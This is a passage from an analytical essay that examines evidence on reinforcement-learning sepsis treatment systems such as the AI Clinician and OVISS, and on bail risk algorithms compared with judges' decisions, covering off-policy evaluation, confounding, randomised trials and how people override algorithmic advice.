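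The team left out any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the training records, so the system could recommend only treatments that doctors had tried in similar patients. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and offered this as evidence that the system doesn't suggest rare decisions. But with 25 treatments available, a doctor picking at random would choose each one 4% of the time, so 5% is barely above chance. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, doctors chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less. Much of the advice was therefore novel in the sense that few doctors would have given it to that patient.

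### Judging a policy from patients whom others treated

Nobody had treated a patient by the new policy, so the team needed off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform from records made under a different one. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the usual method, called importance sampling, with the same sepsis decision. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the co-authors. Each patient in the records gets a weight:

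weight = product over all decisions of (probability that the new policy gives the treatment the patient got ÷ probability that doctors give it).

The estimate is a weighted average of the patients' outcomes, with more weight given to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's advice. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, any patient who received a different one even once gets a weight of zero.

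This leaves few usable patients when the policy is unlike the doctors'. Suppose the records hold 1,000 patients, and that doctors give the advised treatment with the same probability at every decision, independently of earlier ones. The number of patients who got the advised treatment throughout is then:

| Chance that doctors give the advised treatment | 3 decisions | 6 decisions | 13 decisions |
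|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 729 | 531 | 254 |
| 50% | 125 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Patients in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used had an average of 13 treatment decisions each. If doctors' decisions matched the advice half the time, only about one patient in 8,000 would have received the advised treatment throughout.

Unequal weights reduce the information further. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give about as precise an estimate:

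effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose eight patients match the policy at all three decisions. Seven have a weight of 100, and the eighth, whose doctors made three choices that each had a 10% chance, has a weight of 1,000. The formula gives 1,700² ÷ 1,070,000, or about 2.7. The study of 1,000 people is now equivalent to one of fewer than three, and whether the eighth patient survives determines 59% of the result.

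Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by assuming that their policy gave the advised treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%. This keeps every patient in the calculation but adds little information. When doctors choose two treatments equally often and the policy advises one of them, giving the advised treatment multiplies a patient's weight by a factor about 2,400 times larger than giving the other does.

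On a scale from −100 to 100, the team estimated the value of the doctors' treatment in the test hospitals at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for turning such values back into death rates. If m is the share of patients who die, T is the average number of time steps, and γ is the discount per step (0.99 for the AI Clinician), then

value ≈ γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m).

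With records about 14 steps long, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in those hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate between 1% and 2%. Even if the heavily weighted patients had such short records that the discount hardly mattered, the rate would be about 8%. Hope for such large improvements was widespread, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that models of this kind could reduce deaths from around 13% to around 5%. But Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality for 10 to 15 years. It would be very surprising if better doses of two familiar treatments could prevent at least half of the deaths, so the AI Clinician's high score is a reason to suspect the method used to estimate it.

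Confounding, which occurs when something influences both the treatment and the outcome, is a more likely reason than luck in choosing a model. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often. If the records miss part of what made a patient look sick, milder treatment seems to save lives, and a second database of the same kind has the same fault. Luck is probably not the main reason. The team built 500 versions of the system and kept the one that scored best, a procedure open to the optimizer's curse, but the figures above come from the second set of hospitals, which played no part in the choice.

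Confounding also weakens the team's other main finding, that deaths were rarest among patients whose doses matched the advice and rose steadily the further doses were from it. Vasopressor doses matched the advice 58% of the time. But patients were on these drugs only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points came from periods when the system advised no vasopressor and the patient got none. Those patients were presumably less sick to begin with.

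### Objections to the evidence

Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm on 19,275 sepsis patients and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no data on what happened without treatment, so it rated the untried option above one with a known bad record. No clinician would accept that recommendation. The AI Clinician's rule against rare transitions was a sensible protection against this error, though the records still contain little about a dose that five patients received.

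In another of their tests, the algorithm could decide only when to put patients on a breathing machine, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, it no longer overused ventilation compared with doctors. The AI Clinician likewise controlled only two treatments and could not recommend others, such as antibiotics, so some of its unusual advice may be a substitute for them.

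The advice can also depend on random choices made during training. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their patients into 100 states with a clustering program that starts from random points, then repeated the procedure four times with new starting points. The later versions recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Someone who knew the records, the algorithm and the objective still could not have predicted most of the recommendations without running the program. The AI Clinician used the same kind of clustering, with 750 states.

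The choice of evaluation method mattered just as much. When Gottesman and colleagues estimated the value of their learned policy on 50 random divisions of the data, the simplest form of importance sampling produced estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Under a more refined method that relied partly on a model of the patients, the learned policy scored higher than the doctors, but this advantage disappeared when the model was left out. *Position* (2024) describes more than 17,000 further evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Depending on the reward and the evaluation method, policies that chose treatments at random sometimes scored better than the learned ones.

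In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) reported that, under the AI Clinician team's own evaluation method, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues agreed about the scores but disputed their meaning. To evaluate a policy of no treatment, the method discards everyone who received any, so it compares the healthiest patients with all patients. They argued that this could not explain their own policy's score, since that policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This is a fair answer to the charge that the AI Clinician had merely learned to withhold treatment. But their explanation also implies that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care because of who remains in the sample, and policies that do give treatment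 can benefit from a favourable sample too.

Other parts of the critique were weaker. Jeter and colleagues built a model from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, which excludes the hard decision of whether to start one. They also drew conclusions from a single patient's record, which Komorowski and colleagues pointed out was unusual because doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. The two sides also disagreed about the objective. Jeter and colleagues wanted more attention to short-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues answered that, in trials, some treatments had improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and yet led to worse survival. They had the stronger argument, but when the only reward is for survival and comes after a dozen decisions, it is hard to work out which decision led to it.

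More recent work has found problems with dividing patient records into four-hour blocks. Doctors change doses whenever a patient's condition requires it, and an average over four hours can include readings taken after the change. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that forcing irregular decisions into a fixed schedule can produce policies that work well on that schedule but adapt badly to anything less predictable. Testing a policy on old records doesn't reveal this weakness if researchers have divided those records into the same blocks. A hospital could therefore start a clinical trial because of a good score that was partly a result of the fixed schedule.

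Learning algorithms also tend to estimate the performance of their own policies poorly. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested similar methods on stroke treatment, using 44,894 patient records, and found that the algorithms' direct estimates were between 5 and 131 times too high. The AI Clinician's published result did not rest on such estimates. But the stroke paper also cites a measurement that doctors use some of the available treatments up to 6,400 times as often as others, which makes importance sampling unreliable even without confounding.

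All of these difficulties grow as the new policy moves further from what doctors do. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the dilemma: a policy that imitates doctors stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, while one that maximises estimated value drifts towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

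### Earlier vasopressin: the OVISS study

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when a patient already on norepinephrine should start a second drug, vasopressin. Their study, OVISS, covered 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. The team trained a system on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients elsewhere. Each hour, the system chose whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with four short-term measures: blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score, and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.

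The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients outside California, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with the doctors' 0.37. The team counted each hour as following the rule if the doctor's action matched it, then adjusted statistically for recorded differences between patients. Following the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group where 40% would otherwise die, that odds ratio corresponds to about 35% dying.

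The researchers also tried three rules of thumb, which started vasopressin when lactate passed 4 millimoles per litre, when the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7 micrograms, or when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours of shock. All three did worse than the doctors. However, each starts the drug only once a patient is very ill, so the comparison doesn't show how well a simple rule for starting early would do. Since the learned rule recommends the drug for 87% of patients, the obvious rule to compare it with would be "start early in nearly everyone".

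Kalimouttou and colleagues did more than most to check for confounding. They repeated the analysis with two comparisons that should show no effect if the method was sound. One used whether a death fell in an odd- or even-numbered hour as the outcome, and the other tested a rule of starting vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock began. Neither showed a statistically significant association, but the intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate bias.

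They also calculated an E-value, which is the strength that an unrecorded factor would need in order to explain the whole result. Death was common in this group, so the calculation treats the odds ratio of 0.81 as a risk ratio of √0.81 = 0.9, whose inverse is 1.11. The E-value is then

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46.

So a factor associated with both following the rule and dying, by a risk ratio of 1.46 each after the team's adjustments, could have produced the finding even if the rule had no benefit. For the upper end of the confidence interval, the figure is about 1.27, which would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Associations this strong are not unusual in intensive care. The records did not contain the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly matter that much.

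Several variations weakened the result. When the team added features of the hospital and unit for patients in Pennsylvania, the odds ratio was 0.87 and its interval just reached 1, the value that means no effect. A slightly steeper discount on later rewards gave an odds ratio of 0.91, with an interval that also included 1. The association was not statistically significant when the team used two-hour instead of one-hour steps, or when it gave each part of the reward equal weight. Whether a drug saves lives should not depend on the time step used in the analysis, and a doctor has no obvious reason to prefer the weighting that gave a significant result.

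Few patients, moreover, had been treated exactly as the rule advised. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point, only 338 started it in the recommended hour. OVISS is still better evidence than the AI Clinician's original evaluation because it addressed a simpler question, used data from more hospitals and reported the checks with unfavourable results. Its findings make earlier vasopressin a good candidate for a trial. An older randomised trial offers some support, as there was some sign that vasopressin helped the subgroup of patients with less severe shock.

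### A randomised trial of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Random assignment removes confounding, because a patient's condition cannot influence which treatment they are assigned. In June 2026, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues published ARISE FLUIDS, a trial that enrolled 1,000 adults with septic shock from emergency departments at 51 sites in three countries. Half were assigned to get less fluid and immediate vasopressors, and the other half to get more fluid first and vasopressors later. The trial lasted up to 24 hours for each patient, and 963 consented to the use of their data.

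The two groups did receive different care. Over 24 hours, the median patient in the early-vasopressor group got about 1.1 litres of fluid, compared with 2.2 litres in the other group. In the early group, 87% received a vasopressor, usually within half an hour, compared with 68% in the other group, typically after an hour and a half.

| Outcome | Less fluid, earlier vasopressors | More fluid, later vasopressors |
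|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and out of hospital, by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Deaths by day 90 | 79 of 481 (16.4%) | 69 of 479 (14.4%) |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in days ran from −2.7 to 2.7, so a large average benefit or harm on this measure is unlikely. The difference in deaths may well be due to chance. The difference in fluid on the lungs was clear, but doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have been quicker to report the condition in those who received more fluid. An earlier large trial, CLOVERS, had also found that restricting fluid did not reduce deaths.

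ARISE FLUIDS tested a uniform strategy in the same direction as the AI Clinician's recommendations. It did not test advice tailored to each patient, which the AI Clinician was designed to give, or OVISS's rule. Doctors could choose vasopressin from several vasopressors, and similar shares of both groups received it, about 17% of those with data. A uniform strategy could show no average effect if it helped some patients and harmed others, and a system that could tell these patients apart would then be valuable.

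Even so, the trial counts against the size of the AI Clinician's estimated benefit. On average, its policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The trial tested roughly that change, and the most favourable end of the confidence interval was a 15% relative reduction in deaths by day 90, whereas the records had suggested that the policy would prevent at least half of them. The trial also found no meaningful difference in effect between patients grouped by age, sex, severity, lactate, earlier fluids or source of infection. Most of the estimated benefit would therefore have to come from finer distinctions between patients than these. The comparison is imperfect, since the trial's patients were in emergency departments and the AI Clinician's were in intensive care, often at a later stage.

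Neither learned policy has had such a trial of its own. In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready as a medical device". In 2025 researchers from the same group at Imperial College London described such systems as not yet deployed in clinical practice. Published tests of the AI Clinician's advice have used old records and simulated or written cases. Caution is reasonable because an alert system for kidney injury, which the Imperial researchers cite, did well on past data but later worsened outcomes in use.

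### What doctors do with unsafe advice

Everyone who proposes such systems expects a doctor to check the recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well that works with 38 intensive-care doctors at Imperial. Each doctor entered a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients, the doctor examined the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw an AI system's advice and could change the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the AI's recommendation.

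The researchers wrote the advice themselves. Each doctor received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. The unsafe ones called for an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. One was to increase vasopressors dramatically in a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaky heart valves. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients.

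Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are included. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, which excludes such requests, and so makes the doctors look more discriminating than they were. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). The nurse also tried up to three times to talk each doctor out of one decision about unsafe advice. This nearly always failed, but two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation then let it through.

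The protection these rates give depends on how often the advice is unsafe. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, doctors would stop about 42 of the unsafe ones and let 8 through, but they would also stop about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Doctors on a real ward would be busier and under more pressure. The unsafe doses in the experiment were also deliberately extreme, so doctors would probably miss more of the subtler errors.

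Explanations did not obviously help. The screen displayed four kinds:

- how much better the system rated its advice than the alternatives
- how it expected the change in dose to affect the risk of death in the short term
- which five facts about the patient had influenced it most
- which three past cases had influenced it most

Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look at the explanations more often. They also did not look back significantly more at the monitor, the chart or the patient. They seem to have recognised bad advice by comparing it with what they already meant to do. Because every recommendation came with explanations, the experiment cannot measure how well the doctors would have done without them. Festor and colleagues cite research on medical imaging in which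 explanations failed to help doctors identify biased models.

Doctors changed a prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the system's advice. An earlier Imperial experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used written cases based on 24 patients, some chosen because the AI Clinician's doses differed from what doctors had given. Festor and colleagues report that AI advice shifted prescriptions significantly in that experiment too.

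An explanation could also be persuasive without being true. The 2026 system based on a language model selects the treatment before writing its rationale, so that a bad argument cannot affect the choice. But this means the rationale did not produce the decision, so a doctor who finds it convincing has learned little about whether the system chose well.

The experiment did not test the hardest case, in which a dose that most clinicians would reject is right for the patient. Festor and colleagues designed the unsafe doses to be ones that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and had specialists confirm this. They acknowledge that an unusually high or low dose could be right for some patients, since nobody knows the best doses in sepsis. They call the resulting difficulty the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on current care must sometimes recommend what the clinical team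 would not have done, possibly without a usable explanation, and its advice may be better on average but wrong for a particular patient.

A doctor who rejects any advice that looks extreme will catch many of the system's errors but also discard its best discoveries, because the doctor can't tell the two apart when treating a patient. In Go, a player could check a strange move by playing on and seeing who won. But a single patient's outcome doesn't show whether the advice was good, since some patients die after good treatment and others recover after bad treatment.

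The risk of legal liability also gives the doctor a reason to refuse. Festor and colleagues suggest that future studies define unsafe advice partly by which decisions could make the user legally liable. Under such a definition, advice can count as unsafe because it departs from accepted practice, even if it would have helped. If a doctor follows such advice and the patient dies, the doctor has to justify a choice that few colleagues would have made, based on a system that cannot adequately explain its advice.

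## Bail: a risk algorithm against judges

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can let the defendant go, require a payment for release (money bail), or keep the defendant in jail. The hearing often takes only minutes and does not decide guilt. The judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit a crime, though New York law requires judges to consider only missed court dates. A released defendant may hurt someone, while even a few days in jail can make a person lose a job. Jail also makes a conviction more likely, because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, as McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*.

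A bail algorithm can only recommend release, bail or detention, so unlike AlphaGo, it can't produce a new kind of move. Its advice is novel when it recommends an option that judges would rarely choose for that defendant, such as detention for someone nearly every judge would release.

Bail is also easier to study than sepsis. Hospital records don't show the effect of an untried dose, but jail is known to keep defendants from fleeing, so researchers just need to find out what each defendant would do if released. They can see this only for the defendants whom judges did release, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. Suppose that judges never release young defendants with a certain gang tattoo, that most of the young defendants they do release behave well, and that court records don't mention tattoos. An algorithm trained on these records would rate all young defendants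 as safe, including those with the tattoo.

### Comparing strict judges with lenient ones

The best-known attempt to get round this problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on 443,751 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and tested it on another 110,938. It used boosted decision trees, a long series of small flowcharts, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs were age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The paper calls the predicted outcome "crime", but in the New York data, which its main results use, this means failing to appear in court.

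Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Among the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%. The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of this group would miss court. Of those released, 56.3% actually did, and police rearrested 62.7% before their cases ended.

These results don't yet prove that the judges made mistakes, because a judge may know that a defendant is risky and still think jail too harsh. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing judges of different strictness. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is on duty, so judges who work in the same courthouse in the same period see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the slightly stricter judges ranked defendants as the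 algorithm did and merely tolerated less risk, all the extra people they jailed would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only 33.2% did, and the others came from all over the risk scale, including the low-risk end.

The judges and the algorithm therefore disagreed about who was risky. To find out who was right, the team began with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They removed people from this group in order of predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them, and compared the result with what the stricter judges achieved:

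| Who picks the extra people to jail | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second-most-lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, jailing equally many | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, preventing equally many missed dates | 2.8 | 9.9% |

This calculation doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done, but it does assume that the most lenient judges aren't unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the records. If they were, the people they released would have behaved better than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for such a difference and didn't find one.

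### Simulating a court run by the algorithm

The figures usually quoted from this study come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. In the study's final version, which Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, missed court dates fall by 24.7% if the algorithm jails as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could jail 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. No court has tried this, and the simulation assumes that judges follow every recommendation. The team also had to guess how people whom judges had jailed would behave if the algorithm released them. They assumed that each would act like released defendants with similar records, an assumption that the tattoo example casts doubt on.

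The team therefore also tried the least favourable assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court. Under that assumption, the algorithm would reduce missed court dates by about 14% (58% of the original gain) or the number of people in jail by about 19% (44% of the original gain). Some gain remains because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose behaviour is therefore known. A similar simulation, which also counted new arrests, covered 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties and gave reductions of 18.8% in crime or 24.5% in jailing.

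In the New York simulation, ranking people by their risk of missing court also reduced new arrests for violent crime by 15%. This matters because an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates could do harm if judges also had other goals. Black and Hispanic people made up 90.1% of those jailed under the algorithm, compared with 88.9% under the judges, and the team could keep the share at the judges' level with almost no loss of benefit.

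*Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes a later, more cautious analysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions where such errors occur improved outcomes. Whether it should make all the decisions depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

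### Why judges misjudge risk

Judges say they weigh many factors, but their decisions appear much simpler. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a two-factor rule of thumb best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. If Gigerenzer is right, such a rule could still predict well. But in New York, judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

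Judges were also inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, without telling it how any defendant had behaved, so it could learn only the judges' usual practice. When the team used this model to pick the extra 6.6 percentage points of defendants to jail, missed court dates fell by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the judges. Models trained on one judge's cases at a time also beat the judges, so the improvement didn't come only from averaging many opinions. Judges would therefore have done better by applying their own usual standards more consistently, and this part of the algorithm's advantage has nothing to do with novelty.

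The records did not include whatever made judges depart from those standards, but one factor may have been the defendant's appearance. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of the economists behind the New York study, investigated this in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They trained an algorithm to predict from a booking photograph alone whether a judge would jail the person. The photograph accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. They then generated pairs of artificial faces that differed in the algorithm's predicted chance of jail, and asked people to describe the difference. From these descriptions they identified two features, being well-groomed and being "heavy-faced", that were associated with a lower chance of jail.

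The method resembles the attempt to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, but here people could put the pattern into words. It also made judges' decisions easier to explain by revealing influences that no judge would have cited as a reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites this work when listing information that judges use even though it does not help predict misconduct.

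### When judges override the algorithm

The New York simulation doesn't let judges override the algorithm, though almost every real system does. Angelova and colleagues studied overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. For each defendant, judges saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of being arrested again. Judges could be stricter or more lenient than the recommendation, and often were.

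A judge may override a recommendation because of a different view of the defendant or because of a different tolerance for risk. To separate these motives, the team compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released equally many.

If a judge released 80% of defendants, the team compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. Some of those people had been jailed, so the team had to estimate how they would have behaved if released, using differences between judges. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants who are released, the misconduct rate is 12% for judges who release 80% of the group and 13% for judges who release 90%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole low-scoring group.

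On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better, with fewer cases of misconduct at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Good and bad judges overrode equally often, and in cases that looked alike on paper. They had similar demographics, politics and experience, although the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was in how they used information that the algorithm lacked:

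- The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which says little about risk, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff.
- After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people.
- They set money bail more often, whereas the better judges more often required treatment for addiction or counselling.
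- In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race. The better judges put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

So a person can improve on a good algorithm by using relevant information that it lacks, but most of these judges used their extra information badly. The exact shares are uncertain. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful 10% were about six people. The result also depends on extending those lines. With no assumption about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Other ways of making the estimate gave similar results, which supports it but doesn't remove its dependence on such an assumption.

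### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The results of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were much less favorable to algorithms. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history to produce scores for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. County rules then convert these into a recommendation for or against cash bail. From 2017 to 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the hearings and gave the judicial officer the PSA only in those.

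Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. Seeing the PSA increased how often the judge agreed with it by 5.6 percentage points, but did not make decisions significantly more accurate. The judge still went against it in about a quarter of cases.

The team also asked how the PSA would have done without a judge. In the 943 hearings where the judge didn't see the PSA, the two disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant without it, so the researchers could see how the defendant behaved. In the other 89, the judge demanded cash and the PSA would not have. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved without bail, so the team calculated the best and worst cases. Even in the case most favourable to the PSA, it would have imposed unnecessary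 cash bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, its total error rate was also significantly higher. Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, was too harsh in the same way when the team gave it the same facts.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports final results for the whole trial. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% avoided cash bail when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. But the trial found no significant difference in the outcomes the county cared about: new crime (28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it), missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness.

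Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons, though they aren't certain of either. The PSA was poor at telling defendants apart in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seemed to make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave badly without bail but not with it, which would limit the benefit of even perfect predictions.

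### How both sets of findings can be true

The three studies appear to contradict one another, but they compared different things:

| | New York | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Boosted trees, built by researchers | City's own point table | PSA point table and county rules |
| Did judges see it? | No | Yes | In half of hearings |
| Choice studied | Release or jail | Release or jail | Cash bail or none |
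| Algorithm and judge equally strict? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result for the algorithm alone | Better than judges | Better than about 90% of judges | Worse than the judge |

Comparing the judge and the PSA at equal strictness probably matters most. In the Dane County hearings without the PSA, the judge demanded cash from 25% of defendants, and the PSA would have demanded it from 36%. Only about a quarter of all defendants in the study committed a new crime, and 5% a violent one. A tool that demands cash from so many more people will nearly always make more unnecessary demands, even if it ranks defendants fairly well. The county could have reduced these errors by raising the cut-off. The study is good evidence against the PSA under Dane County's rules, but weaker evidence that a judge ranks defendants better than an algorithm does.

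Strictness is unlikely to explain everything, because the PSA also seems to have ranked people badly there. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA with the judge under different weightings of two errors, demanding bail needlessly and releasing someone who then misbehaves. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better when a needless demand counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongful release. Below that the result was inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

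The two studies also examined different choices. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated what would happen if a court jailed the right people, whereas the Dane County trial measured what happened when an official saw a score before setting bail. Jail stops a person from fleeing, but a defendant who pays 500 dollars is released and can still miss court. Judges also differ from one another. If one in ten can beat an algorithm, some courts will have such a judge, and we can't tell from a trial in one county how typical its officials are.

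The trial is the more relevant evidence for a court considering such a tool, because courts give the scores to judges and let them decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that these tools have so far had modest effects at most.

### Recommendations as cover for judges

One reason judges don't simply follow a prediction is that some of their mistakes are more visible than others. If a released defendant commits a murder, the judge's name may be in the newspaper, but nobody will ever know whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. A natural experiment in Kentucky suggests that an official recommendation can change this.

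A Kentucky law of June 2011 added a recommendation against money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges already received each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), and the formula behind it stayed the same. Before the law, 90% of defendants were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation, and finds that decisions not to set money bail rose by 50%.

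The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, so the prediction rather than the recommendation could explain part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, whom judges could usually recognise as low-risk without an algorithm.

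Albright's explanation is that judges could now share the blame with the legislature if a release went wrong. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that judges felt they ought to do what the legislature had asked. Either way, the judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants. They could point to a law to defend those decisions, whereas a doctor in the sepsis experiments who followed unusual advice risked having to defend it alone.

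Recommendations can also give judges cover for harshness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants. They returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A judge who releases someone against such advice has nobody to share the blame with. But judges who fear voters might become harsher even without a recommendation, so this finding is weaker evidence for cover than Kentucky's.

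If judges do use recommendations to protect themselves from blame, some of the accountability for each decision moves to whoever chose the cut-off. In Kentucky that was an elected legislature, which voters can remove but which never sees individual defendants. The judge, who does see them, then has less reason to think about each case.

### Secret scores and simple point tables

A defendant who wants to challenge a score needs to know how it was calculated. The owner of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted about more than a million defendants, keeps its method secret. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables and that outsiders cannot know how the formula combines them. Albright describes COMPAS as a black-box machine-learning model, whereas Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it which suggest that it mostly adds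 up weighted factors. A defence lawyer has little chance of showing that the formula went wrong in one case if researchers disagree about what kind of formula it is.

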